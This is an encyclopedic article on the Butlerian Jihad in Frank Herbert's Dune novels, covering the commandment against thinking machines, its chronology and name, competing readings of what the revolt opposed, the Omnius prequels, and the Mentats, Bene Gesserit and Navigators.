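# The Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's Dune novels

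## What the first novel says about the revolt and its commandment

The Butlerian Jihad is a revolt against computers and other thinking machines in the invented history of the *Dune* novels, a science fiction series by the American writer Frank Herbert. It took place about ten thousand years before the first novel opens, and people in that novel also call it the Great Revolt. It led to a religious ban on machines that resemble the human mind, which is why a civilisation that travels between the stars officially does without computers. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, treats the revolt as the key to understanding the empire in which the story begins.

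In *Dune*, Herbert (1965) calls that empire the Imperium. Its emperor, Shaddam IV, shares power with the Great Houses, noble families that hold planets as fiefs, and with the Spacing Guild, which monopolizes interstellar travel. The desert planet Arrakis is the only source of melange, or spice, a drug that lengthens life and can give users glimpses of the future. The emperor sets a trap for Duke Leto Atreides by ordering him to take over Arrakis. The rival Harkonnen family, with the emperor's soldiers among its troops, kills the duke and retakes the planet. The duke's young son Paul escapes to the Fremen, the people of the deep desert, who take him for their prophet. With their help and control of the spice, he forces the emperor from the throne.

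Herbert wrote five sequels. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul rules while his followers wage a holy war in his name, separate from the Butlerian Jihad. *Children of Dune* (1976) is about his twins. The boy, Leto II, carries the memories of his ancestors and takes power. By *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto II has reigned for about 3,500 years. *Heretics of Dune* (1984) and *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985) take place long after his death, and their main characters belong to the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that trains mind and body and secretly steers politics. Herbert died in 1986. His son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson later wrote prequels that narrate the revolt at length.

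Across the six novels, Herbert describes the revolt only as remembered history, a little at a time. In the first book, nearly all of this history is in a conversation near the beginning, a glossary entry and an appendix on religion.

### Mohiam's lesson

The conversation follows a test in which Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother (a senior member) of the Bene Gesserit, makes Paul put his hand into a box that causes burning pain without injuring it. She holds a poisoned needle to his neck and will kill him if he pulls his hand out. She tells him that an animal would do anything to escape a trap, while a human would endure the pain and wait for the trapper. Paul endures it and asks why she tests for humans. She answers, "To set you free," and explains that men once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed "other men with machines" to enslave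 them.

Mohiam gives the novel's plainest explanation of the revolt's cause in two sentences. She says that people willingly turned their thinking over to machines, and that other men then used machines to enslave them. Kennedy (2020), in *The Softer Side of Dune*, blurs the difference between the masters and their tools, describing machines as the means of enslavement in one place and as the enslavers in another. Herbert returned in the sequels to the question of what people had rebelled against.

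Paul replies by quoting the commandment from memory. Mohiam recognises it as coming from the Butlerian Jihad and the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture that scholars compiled from many religions after the revolt. She then corrects the scripture's wording. She says the Great Revolt "took away a crutch" and human minds had to develop, in schools of which hers is one survivor. Kennedy observes that a discerning reader might ask how far Mohiam's membership of the order affects her history. The question is fair, because Mohiam is telling a boy whom her order may want to use that the loss of the machines was a gain, and the order developed in their absence.

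### The glossary and the three wordings

The glossary entry "Jihad, Butlerian" gives two dates, the commandment and a definition of the revolt as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". Neither Mohiam's lesson nor the appendix mentions conscious robots, and Herbert never explains what they were or what they did. Under "Bene Gesserit", he puts "thinking machines" in quotation marks and adds "so-called", which leaves some doubt whether the machines really thought. He separately defines *jihad* as a religious or fanatical crusade. This suggests that the revolt was not simply a war of survival, though a crusade can have practical grievances behind it.

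The commandment appears in three forms. Paul quotes it as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." The glossary version ends with "a human mind" instead of "a man's mind". Mohiam would have preferred "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind."

Herbert gives no reason for the difference between Paul's version and the glossary's, and it may be a slip. In the English of 1965 "man" commonly meant everyone, and on that reading the two versions forbid the same thing. Taken very strictly, "a man's mind" could mean a particular man's mind, so that the offence would be copying a person, but nobody in the novel reads it that way.

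Both versions forbid making a likeness of the mind, and the word "likeness" recalls the biblical commandment against graven images. Someone who built a mindlike machine for a harmless purpose would still break the rule. But it is hard to decide what counts as a likeness. If doing mental work is enough, even an adding machine is suspect. If likeness depends on how the machine works, or on whether it is aware of anything, a very powerful computer might be lawful as long as it did not reason as humans do.

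Mohiam's verb, "counterfeit", changes the offence, because to counterfeit something is to make a false version that can pass for the real one. Her wording would seem to permit a calculator that nobody mistakes for a mind, but to ban a machine built to pass for a mind, even if nothing inside it is mindlike. She doesn't explain the wording, but the scene suggests a reason. She has just told Paul that the Bene Gesserit "sift people to find the humans", and Kennedy notes how persistently Herbert italicises the word *human* there. Mohiam uses it almost as a title, which a person earns by mastering instinct under pain. She would presumably find a counterfeit human mind much more offensive than a calculator.

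All three wordings of the commandment forbid making a machine like a human mind, but none forbids owning or using one that already exists. None sets a punishment or mentions slavery, although Mohiam's whole argument is about slavery. The crusade also went further than the commandment, since the glossary lists computers in general among its targets, whether or not they resembled a human mind.

### When it happened

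The Imperial calendar begins with the Guild's monopoly on space travel, and B.G. means "Before Guild". The following sequence draws on the glossary and appendices to Herbert's novel. The first date is approximate because it is based on a remark that space travel had influenced religion for 110 centuries before the revolt.

| Event | Imperial date | Distance from the end of the revolt |
|---|---|---|
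| Humans begin to travel in deep space | about 11,200 B.G. | about 11,100 years before |
| The revolt begins | 201 B.G. | 93 years before |
| The revolt ends | 108 B.G. | – |
| Battle of Corrin, which decides the ruling dynasty | 88 B.G. | 20 years after |
| The Guild's monopoly begins | 0 | 108 years after |
| Duke Leto dies on Arrakis | 10,191 | 10,299 years after |

The revolt therefore lasted 93 years according to the glossary. The appendix on religion calls it "two generations of chaos", which would be fifty or sixty years if a generation is twenty-five or thirty. The figures agree if a generation lasts about forty-six years, or if the appendix covers only the worst of the violence. But Herbert counts generations loosely elsewhere too. In the opening pages, Castle Caladan has been the Atreides home for twenty-six generations, while in another appendix the family has ruled the planet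 for twenty. The mismatch over the revolt is too small to support a conclusion.

About 10,300 years separate Paul from the last of the fighting, roughly the time between early farming and the present. Ordinary people in the novel know of the revolt through scripture and schooling. DiTommaso points out that the glossary cites a scholarly work titled *The Last Jihad*, which implies that there had been earlier jihads.

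### From the revolt to the Orange Catholic Bible

Herbert writes Appendix II, "The Religion of Dune", in the voice of a scholar looking back on Paul's time. The scholar does not describe the fighting and covers the revolt in a few lines, in which the masses overthrow "the god of machine-logic" and raise a new principle in its place: "Man may not be replaced."

The principle is broader than the commandment, and it answers a different complaint from Mohiam's. A machine can replace a person without enslaving anyone, by doing the person's work well and obediently. In the appendix, the god that the masses overthrew was their reverence for machines as much as the machines themselves. That reverence did not disappear everywhere. The same scholar describes the rulers of the later Imperium, including the Guild, as agnostics who regard religion as a puppet show for the populace and believe that every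 phenomenon has a mechanical explanation. The scholar later lists the Butlerian Jihad last among the old faiths that still shape belief, which means that by then, ten thousand years after the revolt, it had become a creed as well as an event.

After followers of the various religions had, in the scholar's phrase, "spilled the blood of billions", their leaders hesitantly began to meet, encouraged by the young Guild and the Bene Gesserit. At the first meetings they formed a committee and found that all religions had at least one commandment in common, "Thou shalt not disfigure the soul." In the glossary, this is the supreme commandment of the Orange Catholic Bible. It ranks above the ban on mindlike machines, which is the chief commandment of the Jihad and is preserved in the same Bible. The two might be connected if handing one's judgment to a machine damages the soul, but Herbert doesn't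 make that connection in this book.

The committee was the Commission of Ecumenical Translators. Its 121 delegates, from every faith with more than a million followers, met on a neutral island on Old Earth. They agreed almost at once that their aim was to end the quarrelling religions' claims to hold the only revelation. They then said nothing more in public for over a year. Singers mocked them as the "Old Cranks", and rumours that they were comparing sacred texts set off riots. After about three years they announced that they were working on a single book, free of "all the pathological symptoms" of the religious past, and the violence got worse. Congregations recalled twenty delegates, and one delegate stole a space frigate and dived it into the sun.

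Historians within the fiction estimate that the riots killed eighty million people. The appendix's scholar puts this at about six thousand for each world then in the league, which implies a little over 13,000 worlds, and adds that nobody should pretend the figure is accurate. The toll is small compared with the billions killed in the earlier bloodshed, but it still means that the attempt to make peace between the religions led to deaths on the scale of a world war.

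The Commission finished in its seventh year and published the Orange Catholic Bible, a liturgical manual and a volume of commentaries. Within two months mobs had lynched eighteen of the delegates, and within a year fifty-three had recanted. Opponents called the book a product of "the hubris of reason" and complained that it was full of a seductive interest in logic, a damaging charge so soon after a crusade against machine-logic. Revised versions catered to popular prejudice and relied on the old symbols. The chairman, Toure Bomoko, was one of fourteen delegates who never recanted, but he conceded that the Commission should not have tried to create new symbols. He had to flee into exile, where his life depended on the Guild's silence. The scholar reports that ninety generations later the book had still come to permeate the religious universe.

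The rebels may have had the commandment first, but the wording Paul knows by heart comes from the Orange Catholic Bible, which a committee of translators assembled after the fighting, at some point in the century before the Guild's monopoly was complete. When Mohiam says what that book should have said, she is disagreeing with the translators.

### The name

Herbert never explains the word "Butlerian" in any of the six novels. *Dune notes*, a collection of passages and commentary on Gwern Branwen's website, includes a passage that mentions "the precepts of the Butlerians", so the revolt's adherents were evidently called Butlerians too.

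The usual guess is that the revolt is named after the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902). Kennedy finds in the name a hint, for readers who know it, of Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which also has a destruction of inventions in its background. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel*, the people of Erewhon banned machines many years before the story starts because they feared that machines were evolving so fast that they would soon supplant humanity. That is very close to "Man may not be replaced", although Butler meant the argument as a parody of Darwin's theory. Branwen flatly denies that Herbert named the revolt after Samuel Butler. In another account, Herbert borrowed the name from a friend, the lawyer Frank Butler. The likeness to *Erewhon* is strong enough to make the literary explanation plausible, but nothing in the novels settles the matter.

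O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* suggests that the idea of the revolt, as distinct from its name, may have come straight from the fear of computers in Herbert's own society. O'Reilly's evidence is a 1968 article that Herbert wrote for the *San Francisco Examiner* as a look back from 2068, though O'Reilly admits that it came years after the novel. In an afterword to a later edition of Frank Herbert's book, Brian Herbert traces the idea to two people who abhorred machines, his mother's grandfather, Cooper Landis, and a family friend, Ralph Slattery. In the same paragraph he describes the revolt as a war against machines that had themselves cruelly enslaved humans, which is not what Mohiam tells Paul.

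## What the revolt was against, according to the sequels

Mohiam blames men who used machines to enslave other people. Herbert returns to the revolt about ten times in the sequels, usually for a sentence or two, and the emphasis changes from book to book.

### The later passages

*Dune Messiah* (1969) mentions the Jihad in connection with a fencing machine, a mechanical opponent for sword practice. "Once, they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains," the narrator explains. The Jihad ended that, but the machines, though fashionable, still have an "aura of aristocratic vice." In *Dune notes*, Branwen takes "they" to mean humanity, so that the line describes computers governing people. But the sentences on either side are about fencing machines, and "they" could easily refer to those. In that case, computers once controlled the practice dummies, and the line has no bearing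 on whether they ruled people.

In the same book Paul offers to give his wife Irulan a child, but only by artificial insemination. Mohiam is horrified because she thinks this violates the lessons of the Jihad. In her view, those lessons forbid machines that work like a human mind and even the suggestion "that men might be bred on the level of animals". Her own order has been breeding people for selected traits for generations, so it is hard to take her outrage at face value, but she evidently remembers the revolt as a defence of human dignity. Scytale, a conspirator who watches her closely, notices that the old hatred of computers has spread to mentats, people trained to do a computer's work.

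*Children of Dune* (1976) comes closest to showing the revolt itself. Leto II relives the memory of an ancestor setting out on the Jihad, eager to destroy any machine that simulates human awareness. In a wooden hall lit by flames, he listens to a companion preach. The preacher wants to "negate the machines-that-think" and insists that humans must set their own guidelines because machines cannot do it. He calls the Jihad a "dump program" that will get rid of "the things which destroy us as humans".

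This is odd language for a crusade against computers. The preacher talks about hardware and programming like someone who has worked with them, and he argues that reasoning depends on the program, not the hardware. Taken literally, that would allow a machine to reason. He avoids this problem by calling humans "the ultimate program".

In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto, who has lived for 3,500 years, says the target of the Jihad "was a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says humans had set the machines to "usurp our sense of beauty, our necessary selfdom", the part of a person that makes living judgments, and that the rebels naturally destroyed them. Elsewhere in the novel, he reflects that the engineers of Ix, a planet known for its machines, build devices in the image of the mind, "the very thing which had ignited the ...".

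The last remark is from Darwi Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader in the final two novels, who realises that she has touched on the force that powered the Jihad, "mob motivation". She lives about fifteen thousand years after the revolt, and she is describing the energy behind it. That doesn't establish its cause, because a demagogue can stir up a mob against a real or an imaginary oppressor.

### Human masters

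These passages and the first novel can support three different accounts of what the rebels were fighting. The simplest is Mohiam's, that they were fighting people who ruled through machines. The phrase "aristocratic vice" in *Dune Messiah* fits this account because it suggests that such machines had belonged to the powerful. Leto's word "slaughter" also fits, because it refers to killing rather than to destroying machines. If he chose the word with care, the Jihad killed a great many people, some of them presumably defending the machines or their owners.

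Herbert's journalism supports the same reading. In his 1968 newspaper article, which O'Reilly identifies as "2068 AD", people revolt "against computer control" at the turn of the century, destroy most computers and erase their data. According to the passage O'Reilly quotes, they revolt because someone had used stored data to harass and persecute people whose views differed from the majority's. So the "computer control" in this article is control by whoever has the data, and the computers have no aims of their own.

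In the popular version of this account, given in Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, reliance on machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats, and people feared those who designed and controlled AI more than AI itself. The technocrats are an embellishment, since Herbert never specifies what sort of people Mohiam's "other men" were or whether they had designed anything.

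If the revolt was against a human ruling class, though, its outcome was strange. The commandment it produced forbids a kind of machine but not human masters, and by the time of the first novel humanity has lived for millennia under emperors and hereditary nobles. Perhaps the rebels thought that nobody could rule so completely again without machines, or perhaps they failed. But neither Leto nor the preacher he remembers mentions a master, which is surprising if masters were the main complaint.

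### Dependence on machines

Leto's phrase "machine-attitude" is the best evidence that the rebels were also fighting something in themselves. He doesn't define it, but from the rest of his answer it seems to mean a willingness to let a device decide what is beautiful or right. In discussing the first novel, O'Reilly gives the everyday example of a feverish patient who believes the thermometer rather than his own discomfort.

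The preacher's demand that humans set their own guidelines implies that they had stopped doing so. Mohiam's history also starts with people giving up their own judgment. Herbert seems to have thought that this fault could survive without the machines. In *Dune notes*, he describes a man whose "gods were Routine and Records". The man dutifully repeats the rule against mindlike machines, but everything he does shows that he prefers machines to men and statistics to individuals.

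Dependence doesn't easily explain 93 years of violence, since people don't usually go to war over their own bad habits. A religious movement could have supplied the anger, and both the sermon in *Children of Dune* and Odrade's remark suggest that there was one. Leto's phrase "as much as the machines" also means that the machines were a target in their own right, so a reader who treats the whole revolt as a metaphor for mental laziness goes further than he does.

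Dependence and human masters are compatible, and in Mohiam's account the first opens the way to the second.

### Machines in power

The remaining possibility is that the machines themselves held power. The strongest evidence is the glossary's "conscious robots", because a conscious robot could have its own purposes, and a crusade against such robots sounds more like a war than a campaign against bad habits. The word "guided" in *Dune Messiah* also supports this reading, if it refers to people. The preacher's complaint makes most sense if machines had been setting guidelines for humans. Leto's verb, "usurp", normally describes seizing a throne.

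Each of these is weaker in context. In Leto's account, humans set the machines to usurp a sense of beauty. The preacher says that machines destroy his listeners "as humans", which suggests they lose their humanity more than their lives. Apart from the glossary's two words, no machine in the passages has a name, a plan or a victim. Kennedy slips from men with machines as the enslavers to the machines themselves. The slip is easy to make, and it makes this account considerably more plausible.

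Most of the passages allow for a mild form of machine rule, in which people let machines advise, allocate and decide until nobody remembered how to do without them. This is hard to distinguish from dependence. Very little supports the harsher version, in which machines took power by force and kept it.

### How much the silence proves

Branwen argues in *Dune notes* against a more extreme claim, that the machines tried to exterminate humanity. None of the passages describes this, and Branwen thinks several would be absurd if it had happened. A preacher rallying the survivors of a massacre would be unlikely to complain about who sets the guidelines. People fighting for their lives would not need mob motivation, and "guided" would be a gross understatement of what the machines had done. A ban on autonomous machines would have met the danger, so the appendix's broader principle that man may not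 be replaced would have been unnecessary. Branwen also points out that Paul's sister Alia has ancestral memories of her own, yet wishes for a compliant machine to advise her.

The point about the sermon is good, but the one about mobs is not, because governments in wars of survival have always had to rouse their populations, and frightened people often give in instead of fighting. "Guided" may refer only to fencing machines, in which case it would help neither Branwen nor Branwen's opponents.

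The whole argument also relies on what Herbert left out of only ten or so short remarks, which is weak evidence. Herbert liked leaving gaps. He told McNelly, a literature professor who interviewed him in 1969, that he had explained the Spacing Guild just enough to establish that it existed, so that readers would imagine the rest. He may have treated the Jihad the same way. But he was willing to write about murderous machines, since *God Emperor of Dune* has a vision of them hunting people in a possible future, so it means a little more that he never put them in the past. Even if Branwen is right about extermination, machines could still have governed people without trying to kill them.

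The speakers also have interests. Mohiam's order prospered because the machines were gone. Leto is much better informed because he has the memories of people who were there, but he believes that humanity will die out unless he forces it to change, and a revolt against dependence is a precedent he would want. The memory in *Children of Dune* is less suspect, because he is reliving it and has nobody to persuade. But it is a rebel's memory of a sermon, so it is much better evidence of what the rebels believed than of what the machines had done.

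The best-supported explanation is therefore that the revolt was against dependence on machines. Mohiam, the preacher and the older Leto all describe this dependence, each for different reasons. Within the novels, the evidence for a revolt against human masters comes almost entirely from Mohiam, though the 1968 article makes it likely that Herbert meant what she says. A revolt against machine rulers remains possible, mainly because of two words in a glossary.

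### Herbert's own comments

Herbert wrote about real computers in *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a practical guide to home computers written with Max Barnard. In the extracts in *Dune notes*, he makes fun of the "scare story" that computer intelligence will one day win out over human intelligence. It makes good science fiction drama, he writes, "but it ain't gonna happen". He considers "electronic brains" the most misleading name anyone could have found for computers. He blames how people use their tools and "the beliefs we invest in them". He questions both people's dependence on "limited and limiting systems" and "the power structures that have grown up around such systems".

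Leto and Mohiam make more or less the same complaints in the novels, and *God Emperor of Dune* came out only a year after this guide to home computers. But the guide can't be relied on to explain the novels. Herbert was writing about the machines of 1980, and his calling a machine takeover good drama doesn't rule out his using one in his fiction.

Stone, a staff writer on *Mother Earth News*, interviewed Herbert at length around the time of *God Emperor of Dune*. The Jihad never came up, but Herbert did talk about technology. When some students in his university course on utopias said they could happily do without modern technology, he took them camping in the mountains in cold spring rain. After a night of this, he said, they began to understand that technology is not bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. He complained that most people have no real connection with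 their tools and have to call the building superintendent when a light fails. But unlike the Butlerians, he hoped that new computers would improve communications and help people take back some of the work of big government.

In the 1969 interview, Herbert told McNelly that "the name of the game is power" in the world of *Dune*. That is consistent with a revolt against human masters, though he was talking about the factions of Paul's time. The 1968 newspaper article is the closest he came to explaining a revolt against computers in his own voice, but it describes a different revolt, on Earth in what was then the near future.

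### Omnius and the question of the notes

The robot uprising comes from a trilogy of prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, which began with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* in 2002. In their version, humanity has grown complacent and relies on machines for nearly everything. Twenty ambitious humans, the Titans, exploit this to seize power. They extend their lives by having their brains installed in mechanical bodies, and they rule for a century, until they give too much control to an artificial intelligence called Omnius. It overthrows them and enslaves most of humanity for about nine hundred years. The revolt begins after Erasmus, a robot that experiments on human captives, kills the young son of a prisoner named Serena Butler.

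Brian Herbert and Anderson include both the dependence on machines and the human masters that Mohiam describes, but as prehistory. By the time anyone rebels, the Titans have served Omnius for centuries, and the free humans are fighting an enemy that means to conquer or destroy them. An army fighting such an enemy has no need to worry about its "machine-attitude", and Leto's account of the Jihad would be a very strange summary of that war.

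The plot would be much stronger evidence of what Frank Herbert intended if it came from his papers. In an interview that *Dune notes* reproduces, Brian Herbert says his father's estate attorney told him about two safe-deposit keys, which led to notes for "Dune 7", the sequel his father did not live to write. Anderson adds that Brian then found boxes marked "Dune Notes" in his garage, and that the two of them used a lot of this material for their "House" books, an earlier trilogy set shortly before the first novel. Neither statement concerns the Jihad trilogy. According to an interview republished in *Winds of Dune Author Brian Herbert on Flipping the Myth of Jihad* (Sloan, 2009), Brian Herbert had wanted to write about the Jihad from the start, while Anderson preferred "Dune 7".

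Some fans doubt that there were any substantial notes, citing Frank Herbert's recollection that the story of *Dune* was all in his head until he typed it. This is weak evidence, because Herbert also told McNelly that he had collected folders of material for the book, too much for the article he had planned, and offered to show them to him.

A better objection is that the notes may not have mentioned Omnius. At the end of *Chapterhouse: Dune*, Frank Herbert introduces a mysterious couple, Daniel and Marty, who appear to be highly developed Face Dancers, an engineered caste of shape-shifters. The sequels by his son and Anderson identify them as Omnius and Erasmus. One of the fans quoted in *Dune notes* calls this an irreconcilable contradiction and doubts that Omnius was ever part of Frank Herbert's plan. The contradiction does not prove this, since an author can change his mind between books,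 but nothing in the son and Anderson's account of the papers traces Omnius to Frank Herbert.

Willis McNelly, the same professor, edited *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a multi-author companion book. He later recalled that he and Frank Herbert had planned to write a prequel about the Jihad together, and that Herbert had agreed to his general outline before dying. They had talked mostly by telephone, and McNelly had no written notes from him. The prequel would broadly have followed the encyclopedia, in which Jehanne Butler leads the revolt. Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) reprints part of the encyclopedia's entry, in which the Jihad lost its original purpose once she was gone and "had no higher objective than the destruction of the computers."

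## Mentats, Bene Gesserit and Navigators as replacements for computers

When Mohiam tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch", she implies that people could always have thought for themselves but didn't discover this until they lost the machines. She cites the schools that opened afterwards as evidence. The two chief survivors are her own Bene Gesserit and the Spacing Guild, which her order believes teaches almost pure mathematics. She doesn't list the Mentats, though she has just asked Paul whether he has studied his family's Mentat. Paul replies that he has studied *with* him. Kennedy notes that Mohiam's wording presents the man as an object worth studying.

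O'Reilly describes specialised human training as the replacement for outlawed computer functions. This description fits the Mentats very well, but it fits the Navigators only if the reader infers something left unstated, and the Bene Gesserit have no obvious machine counterpart.

### Mentats

In the glossary to *Dune*, Herbert defines Mentats as citizens trained for "supreme accomplishments of logic" and calls them "human computers". The narrator of *Children of Dune* says more explicitly that the human-computer "replaced the mechanical devices destroyed by the Butlerian Jihad" (quoted in *Dune notes*).

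Mentat training begins in infancy, and the teachers keep it secret from the child because knowing about it might interfere. Once told, a candidate has to agree to continue, and only the candidate can tell whether he is capable of it. Paul Atreides is fifteen when his father tells him that he may have Mentat abilities, and he agrees to continue.

A Mentat memorises reports, accounts and intelligence, and when his employer asks a question, he works out what the facts imply and how events are likely to go. A good example comes late in *Dune*, when Thufir Hawat, the old Atreides Mentat, is a prisoner working for Baron Harkonnen. The Baron knows that the emperor sends convicts to the planet Salusa Secundus, where most new arrivals die, and that the emperor's soldiers, the Sardaukar, are the most feared in the Imperium. He also knows that the emperor's envoy was alarmed when the Baron talked of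 making Arrakis a prison too. Hawat puts these facts together and concludes, as LitCharts' *Book 3, Part 2* recounts, that the emperor trains the Sardaukar on the prison planet. The Baron already had most of the data, but he needed someone to see the connection, which a filing system could not have done.

Early in the novel, the Baron shows off his own Mentat, Piter de Vries, to his nephew. The Baron calls Piter "it", a thing trained and conditioned for certain duties, and says its human form is a serious drawback. He sometimes thinks the ancients had the right idea with their thinking machines, he adds. Piter snarls that those machines were toys compared with him. DiTommaso quotes the rest of his reply, "You yourself, Baron, could outperform those machines."

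Piter is vain and defending his job, and he has never seen one of the old machines. But he gets some support from Bronso of Ix, a historian awaiting execution in *Dune Messiah*, who writes that a Mentat's capacities surpassed those of the forbidden computers. Paul's priests have condemned Bronso for what he wrote, so he is no flatterer, but he too lives ten thousand years after the machines he is judging.

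The Baron complains that Piter is emotional, eats too much spice and can make mistakes. But when Piter asks whether he is training a replacement, the Baron wonders aloud where he would find another Mentat with such cunning and venom. He needs both for the Harkonnen plot, which depends on Yueh, the Atreides family doctor, whose Imperial Conditioning is supposed to make it impossible for him to harm a patient. Piter gets around the conditioning by using Yueh's love for his captive wife. SparkNotes' *Piter de Vries* treats this as a sign that Piter is clever even for a Mentat. Piter also had to understand what a husband would do, which may be easier for someone in a human body. He doesn't foresee that Yueh will want revenge. Yueh gives Duke Leto a false tooth full of poison gas, meant for the Baron, and it kills Piter instead.

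Being a Mentat has other drawbacks. Many drink sapho, a root juice that stains the lips red. According to the glossary, they claim it amplifies their powers. Dune Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, says it doubles or triples those powers and leads to addiction. Mentats also face some of the old hatred of computers. Paul's mother, Jessica, a Bene Gesserit, tells Hawat that his habit of applying logic to everything is "unnatural, but suffered to continue for its usefulness."

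### Hawat's mistake

Jessica says this while defending herself against Hawat, who has concluded that she means to betray the duke. He knows there is a traitor, and he rules out Yueh because nobody has ever heard of a doctor breaking Imperial Conditioning. His men have also captured part of a Harkonnen message, under the Baron's genuine seal, which suggests that the traitor is someone the duke loves. That leaves Jessica, the duke's concubine, who belongs to a secretive order with plans of its own.

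Hawat's reasoning is good, given what he believes. But Piter has already broken Yueh's conditioning and arranged for suspicion to fall on Jessica to mislead Hawat. Like a computer, a Mentat given false information produces false results, and the Baron later explains to one of his officers that this is the way to control a Mentat.

Hawat is still partly to blame for his mistake, even though the data were planted. The duke sees the same message and guesses at once that his enemies want him to distrust Jessica. Hawat establishes that the seal is real but gives too little weight to the possibility that the Baron wanted him to find the message. The duke also loves Jessica, so he may be right for reasons that would not convince a Mentat. Jessica offers Hawat a different explanation, that logic works on problems a person can hold at a distance, but people avoid examining their most personal troubles.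 In her view, Hawat has left his own feelings out of the data.

Irtenkauf (2025), in *Das Computer-Dilemma*, uses the Mentats to argue that intelligence involves more than computing power. Hawat is a good example, since his mistakes don't come from faulty calculation.

After the Atreides defeat, Hawat is still certain that Jessica was the traitor. He remarks that the curse of being a Mentat is that "You can't stop analyzing your data," and Kennedy notes the irony that he is analysing it wrongly as he speaks. The Baron captures him and, as *Rereading Frank Herbert's Dune* (2017) describes, plans to control him with a hidden poison and regular doses of the antidote while winning him over. Hawat serves his enemies for years and learns the truth about Jessica only on the last day of the war. That same day, the emperor sends him to kill Paul with a poisoned needle. Hawat refuses, shows Paul the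 needle and dies, whereas a computer would presumably have worked just as well for a new owner.

### Alia's wish

In *Children of Dune*, Paul's sister Alia comes to wish for a computer in place of her Mentat. She rules as regent for Paul's twins, and the Mentat is her husband, Duncan Idaho, an Atreides swordmaster who died in the first book. The Tleilaxu, who specialise in altering living things, regrew him from his dead flesh and trained him as a Mentat. Early in the novel he works out why Jessica is returning to Arrakis, "in the human-computer fashion which was his gift," and decides that she wants the twins for the Bene Gesserit. Alia thinks he could well be right, but later she stops trusting him. She recalls the commandment and immediately longs for "a compliant machine", which would not have Idaho's limitations. The narrator, following her thoughts, adds, "You could never distrust a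 machine."

The Baron's advice about false information applies to machines too. A machine with no motives of its own can still give a wrong answer, and someone else may have chosen the information it uses. Alia's real aim is obedience. By now her grandfather Baron Harkonnen, one of the ancestors in her memory, strongly influences her mind, which may be why she repeats his complaint about Piter.

Alia's suspicion of Idaho proves correct. He realises what has happened to her and uses his abilities to protect Jessica and the twins from her. Although this is a malfunction from Alia's point of view, it is the best argument in the series for having an adviser who can say no.

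### The Bene Gesserit

Herbert's glossary describes the Bene Gesserit as a school of mental and physical training, founded after the revolt mainly for women. The training starts with the body, and a trained sister can control individual muscles and nerves, including those most people can't control at will. When a sandslide buries Jessica, she slows her body down so that she needs less oxygen. She can also beat an armed desert fighter with her bare hands, and choose whether to conceive and the child's sex.

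A Bene Gesserit sister can also control other people with the Voice. She studies how someone speaks and reacts, then gives an order in the tone that this particular person will obey. Jessica uses it on Hawat during the same quarrel. When he starts to leap from his chair, she tells him sharply that she has not dismissed him, and in the passage that O'Reilly quotes, he nearly falls back into the chair before he can think. He realises that neither logic nor anger would have helped. Herbert thought the Voice was only a moderate exaggeration. According to Kennedy, he said in an interview that anyone who knows a few facts about a person can already influence that person a little by adjusting words and tone.

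Kennedy compares a Truthsayer, a sister who can hear whether a speaker believes his own words, to a lie detector, and the memories that senior sisters inherit from their female ancestors to a data bank. The comparison is useful, but nobody in the novels says that the order set out to replace either device. It mainly teaches judgement and self-command. If the revolt was mainly against what Leto II calls a "machine-attitude", the Bene Gesserit have gone further than the Mentats in correcting it, because they train the faculties that people had stopped using.

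Mohiam's pain test is part of this programme. Kennedy makes the reasonable guess that people who fail it would be easier for machines to enslave. She also notes the irony that the Bene Gesserit prize conscious control but use the Voice to bypass it in everyone else. Mohiam warns Paul about men with machines, but her order can make people obey commands without them.

Over many generations, the Bene Gesserit have also arranged marriages and affairs to produce the Kwisatz Haderach, a man who can survive the drug that opens ancestral memory and see where the sisters can't. The order told Jessica to bear the duke a daughter, intending to mate the girl with the Baron's nephew. She had a son instead because the duke wanted one, and Paul was born a generation early and outside the order's control. DiTommaso observes that late in *Dune* Jessica sees how she has "twisted" and manipulated her son because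 of her training. Paul tells the order that it understood only part of what humanity needed.

Mohiam serves this breeding programme, yet she is horrified when Paul offers artificial insemination in *Dune Messiah*. She seems to object to the method, since the order chooses the parents, often without telling one of them, but they still conceive the child through sex. In *Dune notes*, Branwen asks why the sisters keep to such a slow method when the Tleilaxu claim to have made their own Kwisatz Haderach, and finds no explanation except an irrational loyalty to the Jihad.

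The Bene Gesserit may have a more practical reason to prefer natural conception. It keeps the breeding programme in the hands of women who can control it with their own bodies, whereas a laboratory needs only their cells. They may eventually abandon even this scruple. In *Children of Dune*, Stilgar, the Fremen leader who guards Paul's twins, believes that the sisters want the children's "sperm and ovum without the disturbing flesh which carried them", though he dislikes the Sisterhood and may be wrong.

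### Navigators

Herbert explains the Navigators less than the Mentats or the Bene Gesserit. In *Dune*, Paul asks his father whether they hide because they have mutated and no longer look human, but the duke doesn't know. The two Guildsmen who appear at the end could pass for ordinary men, apart from the deep blue eyes of spice users, which they cover with contact lenses. In *Dune Messiah*, Herbert finally shows a Navigator, or Steersman, involved in politics. LitCharts' *Dune Messiah* describes this Navigator, Edric, as having the hands and feet of a fish. He floats in a tank of orange melange gas.

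A ship between the stars can meet disaster in more ways than a pilot could react to, so a Navigator takes enough melange gas to see some way into the possible futures and picks a course on which the ship arrives. He sees the outcome that a computer would have to predict from data, although the Guild's interest in mathematics suggests that navigation also involves some calculation. DiTommaso points out that the book never explains how the ships work, or how smugglers travel if only the Guild can find a safe course.

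A Navigator's foresight has uses that a navigational computer would not have had. *Rereading Frank Herbert's Dune* notes that the Navigator Edric joins a conspiracy against Paul partly because his presence hides the plotters from Paul's visions.

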